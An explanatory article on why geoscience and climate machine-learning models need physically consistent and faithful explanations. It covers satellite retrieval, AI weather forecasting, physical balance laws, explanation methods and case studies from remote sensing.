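# Why Geoscience and Climate Applications Need Physically Consistent Explanations of Black-Box Predictions

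## Learned models, physical models and explanations in Earth science

A physically consistent explanation of a model's prediction accurately describes how the model made it and cites causes that fit known physical processes. Demand for such explanations grew as deep learning spread through the Earth sciences, where researchers now use it to map vegetation from satellite images, forecast the weather and replace parts of climate models. Physical laws shape these models only through the training examples, unless the designers build in something further, such as physical constraints. Many geoscientists therefore argue that accurate predictions are not enough.

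### From a satellite measurement to a physical quantity

Satellite sensors record radiation in several wavelength bands, and researchers use these measurements to infer what is on the ground, such as the amount of leaf area or chlorophyll. This step is called retrieval. A common target is leaf area index, which is half the total leaf area per unit of ground area. *Physics informed Transformer-VAE for biophysical parameter estimation* (Mensah, Aderinto et al., 2025) estimates it from ten bands of the European Sentinel-2 satellites and three angles describing the positions of the sun and the sensor.

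A radiative transfer model takes a description of the vegetation and computes the light that a sensor would receive. The widely used PROSAIL combines two older models. PROSPECT computes how a single leaf reflects and transmits light, given its chlorophyll, water and dry matter, and SAIL computes what a whole canopy of such leaves reflects. Retrieval works in the opposite direction, estimating the vegetation's properties from the measured light. This is harder because different canopies can produce the same spectrum. A thin canopy of flat leaves may look much like a denser one of upright leaves, so the measurement alone is not enough to tell them apart.

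*Joint Gaussian Processes for Biophysical Parameter Retrieval* (2017) sorts the usual methods by how they use physics. Statistical inversion fits a regression to pairs of satellite readings and field measurements. Physical inversion searches for the vegetation whose simulated spectrum best matches the observed one, which takes more computing but can give more physically meaningful answers. Hybrid inversion trains a regression on simulated pairs, which are easy to generate in large numbers. Mensah and colleagues generated 500,000. Its weakness is that real soils, canopies and sensors differ from simulated ones.

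The word "hybrid" causes some confusion. In most of the literature on weather and climate, a hybrid model combines a physical solver or equation with learned parts. A regression trained on simulations need not fit this definition, because it may contain no physical equation once training ends.

### Numerical weather prediction and reanalysis

Numerical weather prediction solves the equations of atmospheric motion on a grid. Pu and Kalnay (2018) describe it as an initial value problem, in which the computer starts from the present state of the atmosphere and calculates how it changes, step by step, using equations for the conservation of momentum, mass, energy and water vapour. Clouds and turbulence are often smaller than a grid box, so modellers estimate their combined effect with simplified formulas called parameterisations. Physical models therefore also involve a good deal of approximation.

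The starting state must also be estimated, because observations are patchy and contain errors. Forecast centres combine the newest observations with a previous short forecast to get a best estimate of the whole atmosphere, a procedure called data assimilation. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) does this every 12 hours, according to ECMWF's *ERA5*.

A reanalysis applies the same procedure to the past. It uses one modern forecasting system for the whole period, so that a change of software does not look like a change in the climate. ERA5, the reanalysis developers use most for training, gives hourly values from January 1940 onwards on a 31-kilometre grid with 137 vertical levels, according to ECMWF. Its successor, ERA6, will have a 14-kilometre grid. In *ERA6 reanalysis is in production*, Hersbach, Bell and colleagues expect to publish the first data towards the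 end of 2027.

ERA5 combines observations with model output, and it is less certain where observations are sparse. Its water and energy budgets do not close exactly, because each correction towards the observations can add or remove a little of both. These limitations matter because researchers train most AI weather models on ERA5 and commonly evaluate them against it.

### How an AI weather model makes a forecast

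An AI weather model learns from past weather data how the atmosphere changes from one time step to the next. ECMWF's AIFS is one example. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues, 2025) describes the version released in August 2025. The model uses the current state of the atmosphere and the state six hours ago to predict the state six hours ahead, and each prediction becomes part of the next input. Forty such steps make a ten-day forecast, which takes about two and a half minutes on a single graphics processor.

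The model first learned to predict single six-hour steps from ERA5 data for 1979 to 2022. It was then trained on chains of up to twelve steps, using ECMWF's operational analyses. Because any error in one step enters the next, this second stage taught it to continue from its own imperfect output.

The usual training score, the mean squared error, causes a further difficulty. If a model predicts a storm of the right strength slightly too far east, the score penalises it twice, once for missing the storm where it occurred and once for predicting a storm where there was none. A blurred storm over both places has a lower error, so models trained this way tend to produce smoother forecasts the further ahead they predict. *PhysMetrics.Weather* (Kasteleyn, Maier and colleagues, 2026) links this "double penalty" to lost fine detail and underestimated extremes.

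Even so, the models forecast well. McTaggart-Cowan, Magnusson and colleagues (2026) describe *WP-MIP*, a comparison project supported by the World Meteorological Organization. They report that AI models can match leading physical models with a small fraction of the computation, and that newer versions have reduced the faults of the first generation. AI models cannot yet replace physical ones because they produce only some of the fields that weather services need. Some centres therefore build hybrids by running a physical model and repeatedly adjusting its large-scale patterns towards an AI forecast. NeuralGCM is a different kind of hybrid that couples neural networks directly to a physical solver.

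### The physical relationships that forecasts should respect

Physical consistency means agreement with known physical laws and relationships. For the atmosphere, a handful of these do most of the work.

Conservation of mass requires the total mass of dry air to stay constant over a forecast of a few days. Researchers can check this by taking the surface pressure, which gives the weight of the air overhead, and subtracting the water vapour's contribution. Conservation of water requires any change in the atmosphere's total water to equal evaporation minus precipitation. Conservation of energy allows heat, the latent heat in water vapour, gravitational energy and the energy of the wind to turn into one another, but their total can change only by the energy that enters or leaves the atmosphere.

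Hydrostatic balance is the near-equality between gravity, which pulls air down, and the pressure difference that pushes it up. It ties temperature to the thickness of a layer of air:

Φ(upper) − Φ(lower) = R × T × ln(p(lower) / p(upper))

Here Φ is geopotential (roughly height times gravity), p is pressure, T is the layer's mean temperature with a small correction for moisture, and R is the gas constant for dry air. The layer between the 850 and 500 hectopascal levels thickens by about 15 metres for each degree of warming. A forecast in which this layer warms without thickening violates this relationship.

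In geostrophic balance, the horizontal force pushing air from high towards low pressure nearly cancels the Coriolis effect of the Earth's rotation. Large-scale winds away from the equator are close to this balance, so they blow along lines of equal pressure at a speed proportional to the pressure gradient. At 45 degrees latitude, a pressure surface that drops 100 metres over 1,000 kilometres corresponds to a wind of roughly 10 metres per second.

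The last two are approximations, and the real atmosphere departs from them, for instance in storms, so a forecast in perfect balance would also be wrong. Kasteleyn and colleagues therefore compare a model's imbalance with the imbalance in ERA5 rather than with zero.

Designers can push a learned model towards such relationships in two ways. A soft constraint penalises violations during training but does not rule them out, while a hard constraint builds a chosen law into the model's design so that the output cannot violate it. An earlier version of AIFS often predicted negative rainfall, and sometimes more convective rain (rain from rising, unstable air) than total rain. Moldovan and colleagues made both errors impossible by adding a final layer that sets negative rainfall to zero and computes convective rain as a fraction, between 0 and 1, of the total. The layer does not enforce conservation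 of mass or energy, which they left aside.

### Black boxes and ways to explain them

A shallow learner, such as a support vector machine, has few processing stages, and people usually choose its input features. For vegetation, they might choose an index computed from red and near-infrared light. A deep network has many stages and learns its own features from the raw data. Taskin, Aptoula and Ertürk (2023), in *Explainable AI for Earth Observation*, describe how this approach displaced hand-crafted features across remote sensing.

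In a learned model, nobody chose the intermediate quantities, so they have no names or units. The network that Mensah and colleagues trained is small, but it still has 798,358 adjustable numbers. Anyone with the file could write the network out as a formula. Tuia, Roscher and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Collective Agenda on AI for Earth Science Data Analysis*, grant that networks are transparent in this narrow sense, but the formula is far too complex for a person to use. A "black-box model" is one whose inputs and outputs people can see, but whose steps from one to the other they cannot readily follow.

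Opacity is a matter of degree. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (Higgs, Jones and colleagues, 2026) points out that a large physical weather model can also be opaque. However, its parts mostly represent things a meteorologist could name.

One response is to leave the black box unchanged and explain it after it has been trained, which is called post hoc explanation. Many of these explanations are sensitivities or attributions, which are easy to confuse. Sensitivity is how much the output changes when an input changes slightly. Attribution divides a prediction among the inputs, or divides the difference between that prediction and the model's prediction for a reference input, called the baseline.

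In a model that predicts rainfall from humidity and wind, the sensitivity to humidity is the extra rain the model would predict if the air were slightly damper. An attribution with an average day as its baseline divides the difference between today's predicted rain and the average day's between humidity and wind. If today's humidity is exactly average, humidity gets no share of that difference, even if the model is extremely sensitive to it. A high sensitivity and a zero attribution can therefore both be correct.

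Meteorologists studied the sensitivity of forecasts long before deep learning. The adjoint method traces a forecast quantity, such as the strength of a cyclone, back to the initial conditions it is sensitive to. The same mathematics gives the sensitivities of a neural network, so researchers can compare them with those of a physical model.

The other response is to build an interpretable model, one whose parts people can understand directly, such as a linear regression or a small decision tree. A network that must predict named concepts before giving its final answer is also at least partly interpretable; Tuia and colleagues cite one that rates the beauty of landscapes this way. Taskin and colleagues report that accuracy typically falls as interpretability rises, but Tuia and colleagues say that several applications have shown otherwise.

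These papers define interpretability and explanation differently. Some of the differences reflect real disagreement, but many are just labelling. Higgs and colleagues use "interpretability" for models that people can understand directly and "explainability" for approximate understanding through post hoc methods. Tuia and colleagues speak of "post-hoc interpretability", so they count a heat map of influential pixels as interpretation. For them, as for Roscher, Bohn and colleagues (2020) in *Explain It to Me*, it becomes an explanation only when someone adds knowledge of the subject. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) ties interpretability to a model's form and inner workings.

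### Three questions about physical consistency

The literature often merges three questions that need different evidence.

- Does the output obey physical laws? The forecast itself is enough to check this. Negative rainfall is a failure whatever went on inside the model.
- Does the model respond to its inputs as nature does? Here researchers have to change the inputs, or compute sensitivities, and compare the result with known physics.
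- Does the explanation truly describe the model? This is a comparison between the explanation and the model, and nature does not come into it.

The last question is the easiest to overlook, because an explanation that matches a scientist's expectations is so persuasive. Tuia and colleagues warn of confirmation bias here, and Higgs and colleagues note that an explanation can fit prior understanding and still misrepresent how the model produced its prediction. Conversely, Roscher and colleagues observe that a model does not have to be restricted to physically plausible outputs to be explainable.

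Higgs and colleagues separated the questions in an experiment with the Lorenz-63 system, three linked equations from 1963 that are a standard simplified model of chaotic weather. The system's state circles in one of two lobes and occasionally crosses to the other. They trained a small network to predict the state a short time ahead, and its forecasts accounted for 99.99 per cent of the variation in the test data. Because the equations are known, they could also compute how the future state truly depends on the present one.

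The network's sensitivities matched the true ones best in the unstable corridor between the lobes, where its forecasts tended to be worse, and poorly inside the stable lobes, where it forecast best. This is probably because errors hardly grow in the lobes, so a network can respond to its inputs in the wrong way and still produce a nearly correct forecast.

The network's outputs followed the physical system almost perfectly, but in places its responses to changes in the input did not. The explanation was accurate throughout, since a network's sensitivities are exact derivatives of the network itself, but the network had partly learned the wrong dynamics. Someone looking only at the forecast scores would have concluded that it had learned the system best in the lobes.

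## The argument that accurate predictions are not enough

The Lorenz experiment is a small, clear example of a problem that geoscientists complain about in learned models generally. In their review, Taskin and colleagues write that black-box models tend to perform better than shallow learners but do not necessarily meet the needs of remote sensing, because predictions and decisions in that field have to take physical structures and processes into account. They attribute this view to many published studies and cite two.

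Lary, Alavi and colleagues (2016) make a related but different argument in *Machine learning in geosciences and remote sensing*. They call both neural networks and support vector machines, which are shallow learners, black boxes, and object that neither method produces an equation people can use. They favour genetic programming, in which a computer generates many candidate formulas, keeps the ones that fit the data best and recombines them over many generations. One study they describe used such methods to predict the compressive strength of limestone, and its model accounted for 95 per cent of the variation. People can read a formula like that, but the procedure does not ensure that it agrees with the physics of rock. Lary and colleagues do not ask for such agreement, and they do not compare deep networks with shallow learners. They think machine learning is ideal where theory is incomplete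 and observations are plentiful.

Blair, Henrys and colleagues (2019), in *Data Science of the Natural Environment*, worry that climate change may take the environment into states that nobody has observed, while modellers mostly train, calibrate and evaluate their models on historical data. They want scientists to combine models of physical processes with models learned from data. They do not discuss black boxes or shallow learners.

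The citations support parts of the claim. It is a fair enough description of what many people in the field think, although the field has not been unanimous. *Deep Learning in Remote Sensing* (2017) described opinion as divided on whether researchers should embrace deep learning as the key to everything or resist it as a "black-box" solution.

The argument is easier to find in three other papers. In *Deep learning and process understanding for data-driven Earth system science*, Reichstein, Camps-Valls and colleagues (2019) call better predictive accuracy "important but insufficient". In *Living in the Physics and Machine Learning Interplay for Earth Observation*, Camps-Valls, Svendsen and colleagues (2020) go further and call accurate predictions "just a tiny part of the whole problem". They add that learned models very often violate elementary laws such as the conservation of mass and energy.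 Tuia and colleagues warn against "blind faith in data science" and want models to be consistent with the processes they describe and accountable for the decisions they lead to. Gustau Camps-Valls is an author of all three papers, so they are less independent than they may look.

### Four premises

None of these papers sets the argument out step by step. Put together, it has four premises:

1. Different physical states can produce the same measurement.
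2. Test data usually resemble training data.
3. People need predictions for places and times where nobody can check them.
4. Scientists want to learn how the Earth works as well as predict what it will do.

Retrieval is the standard example of different states producing the same measurement, but the problem extends beyond retrieval. Reichstein and colleagues describe geoscientific problems as often "underconstrained", meaning that several answers fit the data. A model can then do well on both training and test data and still be badly wrong in other conditions.

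Ordinary testing does little to reveal this. Lary and colleagues describe the usual procedure, in which researchers set aside a random part of the data for what they call a "completely independent validation". The model wasn't trained on those examples, but they come from the same places, years and instruments as the rest, so any gap or accidental correlation in the training data is probably in the test data too. In one dataset that Camps-Valls and colleagues use, with satellite observations from 577 sites, the leaf area index averages 1.25 and never exceeds 6.5. The vegetation simulations they combine with it average 3.0 and go up to 10.5. Testing a model on a random sample of the real data would therefore reveal very little about its accuracy for the densest canopies.

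People often care about predictions that are hard to check against observations. Nobody can check a projection for 2080 today. Predictions of present conditions can be nearly as hard to check where observations are sparse. Blair and colleagues count only about 20 weather stations on the Greenland ice sheet, or roughly one for every 85,000 square kilometres, an area the size of Austria.

Even if a model's predictions were perfect everywhere, researchers would still want to learn about the processes involved. Camps-Valls and colleagues want to know how variables relate to one another, and want models simple enough to analyse. Tuia and colleagues argue that learning about processes will require learning causes and effects, because a model that only approximates the world does not explain it.

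These premises do not all lead to the same demand. Some are better reasons for wanting physically consistent outputs, and others for wanting explanations.

| Premise | Why it supports consistent outputs | Why it supports explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Different states can produce the same measurement | Physical laws rule out some of the candidate answers | An explanation can reveal what the model used to choose among the rest |
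| Test data resemble training data | Conservation laws still hold in new conditions | An explanation can reveal reliance on a correlation that may not hold elsewhere |
| Nobody can check some predictions | People can check a law without any observations of the outcome | A true explanation gives some reason to trust or distrust the prediction |
| Scientists want to learn about processes | Little support, since a consistent output may teach nothing | Strong support |

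Reichstein and colleagues keep the two demands apart and list interpretability and physical consistency as separate challenges, and Tuia and colleagues separate them too.

The argument is strongest as a case against relying on test scores alone. It does not establish that explanations are the only or best remedy. To check whether a model will fail in a new region, researchers can leave a whole region out of training and test the model there. Reichstein and colleagues also recommend tests on synthetic data from physical models, which can cover conditions that the observations lack. Such tests may be more useful than an explanation to someone who only wants reliable predictions, but they are much less useful for finding out why photosynthesis is rising.

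### A worked example with two canopies

A simple formula shows how this works in practice. Seen from directly above, the fraction of the ground that is visible through the gaps in a canopy is approximately

gap fraction = exp(−0.5 × clumping × leaf area index)

The clumping index is 1 when leaves are scattered at random and falls as they bunch into shoots and crowns. Bunched leaves overlap, so it takes more of them to hide the same amount of ground. The 0.5 applies to leaves that face in all directions equally.

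A crop with a leaf area index of 2 and a clumping index of 1 has the same gap fraction as a conifer stand with a leaf area index of 4 and a clumping index of 0.5. In both cases the exponent is −1 and the gap fraction is 0.368. The conifers have twice as much leaf, but someone who knows only the gap fraction cannot tell the two apart. The formula rules out some combinations, such as a leaf area index of 4 with no clumping, which would give a gap fraction of 0.135. But any combination in which the clumping index times the leaf area index equals 2 would give 0.368.

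Suppose that a network estimates leaf area from the gap fraction alone, and that 90 per cent of the training sites with a gap fraction of 0.368 are crops and 10 per cent are conifers. Training with the mean squared error pushes the network's estimate towards the average leaf area at these sites, which is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 4 = 2.2. Its root mean square error there is 0.6, which may look acceptable. In a region with only conifers, the same network's estimate would be 1.8 too low at every site with this gap fraction.

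Suppose the developers try to improve the network by adding elevation as an input, and that in the training region all the crops grow below 1,000 metres and all the conifers above. The network can now infer leaf area from elevation alone, predicting 2 below that line and 4 above it. These predictions will be correct at every training site and in a random test sample from the same region, so the network will get a perfect score.

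This works as long as trees grow above the line and crops grow below it. In a country with conifer plantations at 200 metres, the network predicts a leaf area of 2 where the true value is 4.

A physical check on the output would not catch this error, because a leaf area of 2 is physically possible and, together with a clumping index of 1, reproduces the measurement exactly. Even if the developers made the network output both quantities and required their product to be 2, the wrong answer would still satisfy that rule.

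An accurate explanation would show that changing only a site's elevation in the data, from 900 to 1,100 metres, doubles the predicted leaf area. An ecologist would immediately recognise that the network is using elevation as a proxy for vegetation type, and could ask whether that proxy will hold in the next country. But the explanation would not correct the prediction. Correct predictions require a measurement that responds to clumping, such as views of the canopy from several angles.

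In practice, a network with dozens of correlated inputs can spread its reliance on vegetation type across many of them without any one of them looking suspicious. Proxies are also not always bad. Elevation does influence what grows where, and a user who stays within the training region loses nothing by relying on it.

### Three levels of understanding

In *Moving beyond post hoc explainable artificial intelligence*, O'Loughlin, Li and colleagues (2025) propose three levels of understanding for judging whether to trust a model. This team of philosophers and atmospheric scientists bases its standard on how climate modellers have diagnosed errors in physical models over several decades.

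Instrumental understanding is knowing how well a model performs, such as its error on a given test. A lot of published work goes no further. O'Loughlin's team reviewed 178 papers on AI, collected in October 2023 from three major journals in weather, climate and Earth-system modelling, and classed 132 of them as black-box applications.

Most post hoc explanations aim at statistical understanding, which means being able to relate a model's outputs to its inputs in a way that makes sense. O'Loughlin's team give the example of three networks that González-Abad and co-workers trained to turn coarse climate data into detailed local temperatures. Sensitivities showed that one of the networks relied most on air temperature at four levels of the atmosphere when predicting temperatures near the ground in North America. This is reassuring because the two are physically related, but it does not explain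 how the network calculates one from the other.

Component-level understanding means being able to identify which part of a model makes it work or fail. The main example is a 1995 study by Gleckler and co-workers. An atmospheric model calculates how much heat passes through the sea surface at each latitude, and from this researchers can work out how much heat the ocean would have to carry north or south to balance this exchange. Gleckler and co-workers did this for the models of the time and found that the implied transport in the Southern Hemisphere was in the wrong direction, northward and away from the pole.

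They suspected that clouds were the cause, because the models were known to disagree considerably about how clouds affect the Earth's radiation. To test this, they replaced the simulated effects of clouds on radiation with observed ones and repeated the calculation. The calculated ocean heat transport then turned towards the pole, as it should.

O'Loughlin and colleagues argue that Gleckler and co-workers gained more than statistical understanding, even though they only swapped one set of output data for another. Their reasons are that the swap isolated the clouds as the cause, and that there is a clear physical link between clouds, radiation and the heat entering the ocean. This seems right, although the swap could not show which assumption inside the models' cloud calculations was wrong.

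In another of their cases, researchers got further and found the mistake inside the model. Version 2 of the Community Earth System Model, an American climate model, warmed too much in response to greenhouse gases, and the standard comparison simulations had not exposed the problem. Zhu and co-workers found it when they simulated the coldest part of the last ice age and the model became unstable. When they put back the previous version of the code for cloud droplets and ice crystals, the model behaved normally. This led to the discovery that some of the particle concentrations in the new code were wrong. The case also shows that a physical model can pass the usual tests and fail outside familiar conditions.

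Learned models can have parts like this too. In 2022 Pathak and co-workers built an AI weather model that became unstable in forecasts longer than about ten days. The model split weather maps into waves using a Fourier transform, which treats a map as a flat sheet whose opposite edges join up. The Earth is a sphere, so the method breaks down at the poles. Bonev and co-workers replaced these waves with spherical harmonics, waves that fit on a globe, and the new model stayed stable for up to a year. O'Loughlin's team argue that post hoc explanations would have helped little here, because they relate inputs to outputs and the fault was in a step between them. The team also cite networks that Beucler and co-workers built with layers that enforce conservation laws.

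Bau and co-workers looked for meaningful parts in a trained image-generation network and found groups of units that drew trees or doors. When they switched off the tree units, the trees disappeared from the picture and the rest of the scene stayed the same. Nobody had designed those units to draw trees. We can therefore sometimes understand a network's components without having designed them for a purpose, although designing them that way makes this much easier.

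The higher of the three levels are not always better. O'Loughlin and colleagues themselves say that a robust statistical relationship can be more useful than knowing what one component does, because much of a model's behaviour comes from components interacting. Understanding a component also doesn't guarantee that it is physically right. For example, Fourier transforms were very well understood in 2022, but they were still the wrong tool for a sphere.

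### Rudin's case for interpretable models

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin takes a more radical position in a 2019 paper that O'Loughlin and colleagues discuss. She argues that scientists should stop trying to explain black boxes after the fact and instead work with subject experts to build models that are interpretable from the outset. In her view, many so-called explanations are summary statistics that show how predictions tend to vary with the inputs, and they may not accurately reflect what the model computes.

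LIME, a popular explanation method, illustrates this. Taskin and colleagues describe how it makes many slightly altered copies of one input, runs the model on all of them and fits a linear regression to the results. The regression's coefficients serve as the explanation. But the regression is a second model, which people could use in place of the black box if the two matched everywhere. If they don't match, the regression is wrong for some inputs, and the user may not know which ones.

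This argument is strong against simplified stand-ins for a model but weaker against sensitivities, which are exact for the network itself, though they can mislead in other ways.

According to Taskin and colleagues, most researchers assume that an interpretable model would not be good enough, and explain black boxes instead. For estimating leaf area from ten satellite bands, trying an interpretable model first takes little effort. For forecasting the whole atmosphere at many levels, it is harder to imagine a model that is both competitive and interpretable throughout. O'Loughlin and colleagues ask for less than Rudin does. They want some components that people can understand, and they see post hoc explanation as useful but limited.

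### Objections and replies

Weather forecasters can answer much of this by comparing their forecasts with the weather that follows, every day and all over the world. They could argue that if one model is consistently more accurate than the others, it doesn't matter how it makes its predictions.

This objection is strong for everyday weather forecasts a few days ahead, because frequent checks in varied conditions are about the best evidence of reliability there is. Such checks are not available for climate projections, or for retrievals in places where nobody takes measurements on the ground. Rare extremes are also a problem, because even decades of daily checks include only a few of them.

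The choice of test also matters. In a case study, Blair and colleagues compared simulated and observed temperatures at 13 sites in Greenland, focusing on extremes. The regional climate model missed 16 to 41 per cent of the energy available for melting at selected locations, largely because it represented very high temperatures poorly. They conclude that annual or even seasonal averages are not enough to test a model. This was a physical model, but a learned model with good average scores could hide the same weakness. However, checking the extremes was enough to find the problem here, without an explanation of the model.

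A second objection is that large physical models are also opaque, so neural networks should not be held to a standard that physical models do not meet. Reichstein and colleagues concede this opacity in Earth system models, and Blair and colleagues concede it in regional climate models.

Philosophers of science disagree about how well climate models can be understood. Lenhard and Winsberg argued in 2010 that these models have only "fuzzy modularity", meaning that the parts affect one another so much while the model runs that the behaviour of the whole is not a simple sum of what each part does. O'Loughlin and colleagues accept much of this, since no person can know all the code of a modern climate model or follow its calculations as it runs. But they think Lenhard and Winsberg are too pessimistic, because modellers have repeatedly traced errors to particular components. Following Jebeile and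 co-authors, they say that understanding comes in degrees.

Knüsel and Baumberger, also philosophers, see less of a difference between physical and data-driven models. They argue that people can understand either kind by manipulating it until they can anticipate, at least roughly, how it will behave. O'Loughlin and colleagues see their own analysis as similar in spirit, but they do not think all manipulations are equally useful, because changing the inputs and watching the outputs does not show how the model produces its results.

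The disagreement is partly about the purpose of understanding a model. A forecaster who has learned that a model tends to weaken storms over warm water can correct for this without knowing the cause, but a developer who has to fix the model needs to know which part to change. The objection therefore refutes the claim that physical models are transparent and learned ones are not. A real difference remains, because people can often replace the faulty part of a physical model.

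The third objection is that confirmation bias may lead an expert to accept a false explanation. O'Loughlin and colleagues share this worry, citing Rudin and the philosopher Sam Baron. Explanation methods also often disagree about the same prediction, so a researcher can choose the explanation that looks most sensible.

The risk is greater in the geosciences than in computer vision, where many of these methods originated. According to Taskin and colleagues, early remote sensing studies adopted them with almost no adaptation. When a network recognises a cat in a photograph, anyone can see whether the highlighted pixels are on the cat, but nobody can tell just by looking at a map of sea temperatures which patches should matter for rainfall three months later. The expert has to use theory to judge the explanation, even though the explanation was supposed to be a check on whether the model agrees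 with theory.

One reply is to test the explanations. Bommer and co-workers propose five measures for climate science, which O'Loughlin and colleagues summarise. Three are sensible tests of whether an explanation is true of the model. They check whether changing the inputs marked as important changes the prediction, whether the explanation stays nearly the same after tiny changes to the input, and whether scrambling the network's weights changes the explanation. The other two measure whether the explanation highlights a region the user has chosen in advance and whether it is concise. An explanation can do well on both by matching what people expect or like to see, so they offer much less protection against this objection.

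O'Loughlin and colleagues regard such measures as a useful addition to component-level understanding but no substitute for it, because the measures mostly examine the inputs and outputs of the explanation method, much as the method examines the inputs and outputs of the model. That description is fair, but the measures are still useful. In the canopy example, someone who changed the elevation and saw the predicted leaf area double would have learned something true and important about the network without looking inside it.

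Finally, requiring results to agree with known physics could hinder discovery. If scientists reject every result that doesn't fit what they already believe, they can never learn anything new from a trained model. The best evidence for this objection comes from supporters of physical consistency.

Reichstein and colleagues describe a small neural network that researchers trained on measurements of carbon dioxide passing between land and air. The network had a single hidden layer and was a black box by the field's definitions. It detected an increase in respiration in spring, when roots were growing. Nobody had quantified this increase before, and the carbon-cycle models of the time did not represent it well.

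Their other example is photosynthesis. Machine-learning estimates based on observations indicated that climate models were overestimating photosynthesis in tropical rainforests. Researchers investigated the mismatch rather than dismissing the estimates as inconsistent with the physical models, and developed a better description of how light passes through a canopy. This improved the estimates in other regions too, and brought the models closer to measurements on individual leaves.

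The objection is right that a result can disagree with a physical model without disagreeing with physics. A climate model contains conservation laws, which almost nobody expects a satellite dataset to overturn, and parameterisations, which the modellers used because they had nothing better. In the rainforest case, the weak point was a simplified treatment of light in the canopy. Insisting on agreement with existing models would have prevented the discovery, though insisting on the conservation of energy would not have.

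Hybrid models can build in this distinction. For water moving through a plant, Reichstein and colleagues suggest using the established equations for the transport and letting a network learn how the plant regulates it, which is poorly understood. Deciding which parts of the theory are secure enough to impose is difficult. If researchers impose too much, the network can only reproduce what their simulations already contain, a limitation that Tuia and colleagues see in many networks trained to imitate physical models.

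Reichstein and colleagues do not always keep to the distinction themselves, since they also recommend that the predictive ability of machine learning should be "at least consistent with the patterns observed in physical models". This makes more sense as advice about testing than as a strict requirement, which would have counted against the photosynthesis estimates that they praise. Researchers can test a learning method in a simulated world, where they know the right answers, and still accept that its results from real observations may contradict the simulation.

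## Case studies of explained models in satellite remote sensing

Most published explanations of satellite models come from case studies, in which researchers train a model for one task, explain it and check whether the explanation makes physical sense. Höhl, Obadic and colleagues (2024) systematically reviewed this literature in *Opening the Black-Box*. They searched three databases for papers published between January 2017 and October 2023 and found 964 after removing duplicates. They screened the abstracts and then the full texts, kept 147 papers, and added 60 from their own libraries. They included papers that used an interpretable model, such as a decision tree, only if those papers also discussed what the model had learned. They estimate that papers applying machine learning in remote sensing outnumber papers explaining such models by about 70 to one.

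### Common methods and missing tests

Höhl and colleagues sorted the explanation methods into families. A paper that used several methods can count in more than one row.

| Family of methods | How it works | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Local approximation, mostly SHAP | Approximates the model around one input with a simpler formula | Over 94 |
| Backpropagation, mostly class activation maps | Traces the output back through the network's layers, often to draw a heat map | 72 |
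| Perturbation | Hides or changes inputs and records how the prediction changes | 56 |
| Embedding space, including attention weights | Examines values inside the network | 35 |
| Interpretable by design | Uses a model that people can read directly | 15 |

SHAP divides a prediction among the inputs by averaging how much each one changes the prediction when it is added to different combinations of the others. Researchers mostly applied local approximation methods such as SHAP to ensembles of decision trees, so much of this literature is not about deep networks. In more than 65 per cent of these papers, they used no other kind of explanation. SHAP assumes that the inputs are independent, and Höhl and colleagues warn that remote sensing data often violate such assumptions.

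Mapping land cover was the most common task, with 36 papers, and the other large groups were agriculture and natural hazards. Researchers usually wanted to check whether they could trust a model, and few wanted to justify individual decisions to the people affected by them.

Over 90 per cent of the studies offered only anecdotal evidence that their explanations were good, typically a few example images the researchers picked themselves. Only 15 used numerical tests. In one of these, Kakogeorgiou and Karantzalos compared ten explanation methods on land cover and found no clear winner. The three methods whose explanations changed least when the input changed slightly also gave the coarsest pictures. One of the three was LIME, a local approximation method, so this study is an exception to the reviewers' statement that nobody had numerically tested such a method in remote sensing.

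The only user study was also small, with five crop-modelling experts. Paudel and co-workers asked them to score the importance of a model's inputs, compared their scores with SHAP's, and then asked whether they agreed with the explanations. The experts could follow the explanations and learned from them, but the task was hard and they could still have misunderstood the model. Even a larger survey of this kind would mainly measure whether experts find explanations plausible.

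The review supports the complaint by Taskin and colleagues about unadapted methods. Höhl and colleagues found no adapted method from before 2021, and half of those they found came from the last year they covered. *Survey on Remote Sensing Scene Classification* (2026) still warns that methods made for ordinary photographs may not suit satellite images.

A satellite image has more channels than a photograph, and each channel carries different physical information. A heat map shows only which places mattered to a prediction, while a ranking of channels averages over all places. *Spectral-Spatial Interpretation* (2026) proposes scoring every combination of place and channel. A user could see, for example, that short-wave infrared mattered inside a burn scar and near-infrared mattered at the edge of the vegetation. An expert can check these scores against physics much more easily than a heat map,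 although the extra detail does not make them more faithful to the model.

### Bringing physical knowledge into the explanation

Höhl and colleagues think explanation and physics-aware machine learning should help each other. Physical knowledge gives a model quantities that experts recognise, and explanations can help experts find faults in their physical assumptions.

Their main example of physical knowledge helping a model is classifying sea ice. Radar satellites send out microwaves and record the echo, which depends on how the surface scatters them, so the images are hard for people to read. Huang and co-workers used the physical scattering properties of unlabelled radar images to sort them into recurring patterns. They trained a network to predict these patterns before teaching it to classify types of ice. The network produced similar internal values for images of the same class even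 when they looked different, and it classified ice better than a network trained on labels alone.

An expert can describe such a network's internal groupings in terms of scattering, which is an advantage over features that have no name. However, the extra training only encourages the network to use physical differences between surfaces, and the network may still also use other cues, such as a sensor artifact that correlates with one type of ice.

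To look for faults in a physical model of lightning, Silva and co-workers trained an ensemble of decision trees to predict the model's errors, measured against satellite observations, and then applied SHAP to the ensemble. The results suggested that the lightning model had trouble with heavy convective rain and varied land cover. This is a sensible use of a post hoc explanation, because the modellers can check for these faults in the lightning model itself.

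### Crop models and their plausible drivers

Crop studies are useful for judging whether explanations are plausible, because agronomists already know a lot about what the models should use. Höhl and colleagues describe a study in which Wolanin and co-workers used a neural network to predict crop yields from vegetation indices and weather data through the season. They computed attributions with an adapted form of class activation mapping and also ran the network under different weather scenarios. Two other teams explained a different type of yield network, which processes the season step by step, and both concluded that high temperatures during the growing season reduce yields.

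Heat damages crops, so this driver is plausible, and it is somewhat reassuring that two teams identified it independently. But hot seasons are often dry too, so a network could use temperature partly as a proxy for water stress and produce much the same attributions. Running the model with hotter weather, as Wolanin and co-workers' scenarios could do, shows how the network responds to heat but not whether real crops would respond the same way.

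Land-cover studies have the same ambiguity. Slope ranked as the most important input in two studies that explained random forests (ensembles of decision trees), and elevation ranked first in another. Terrain could be a real influence on land cover or a proxy like the one in the canopy example, and an importance score does not distinguish between the two.

Campos-Taberner and co-workers classified land use from Sentinel-2 images taken throughout the year. They altered the inputs to see which ones mattered, and found that the summer images and the red and near-infrared bands contained the essential information. They wanted an explanation because the European Union pays farmers partly according to how they use their land, and farmers should be paid fairly.

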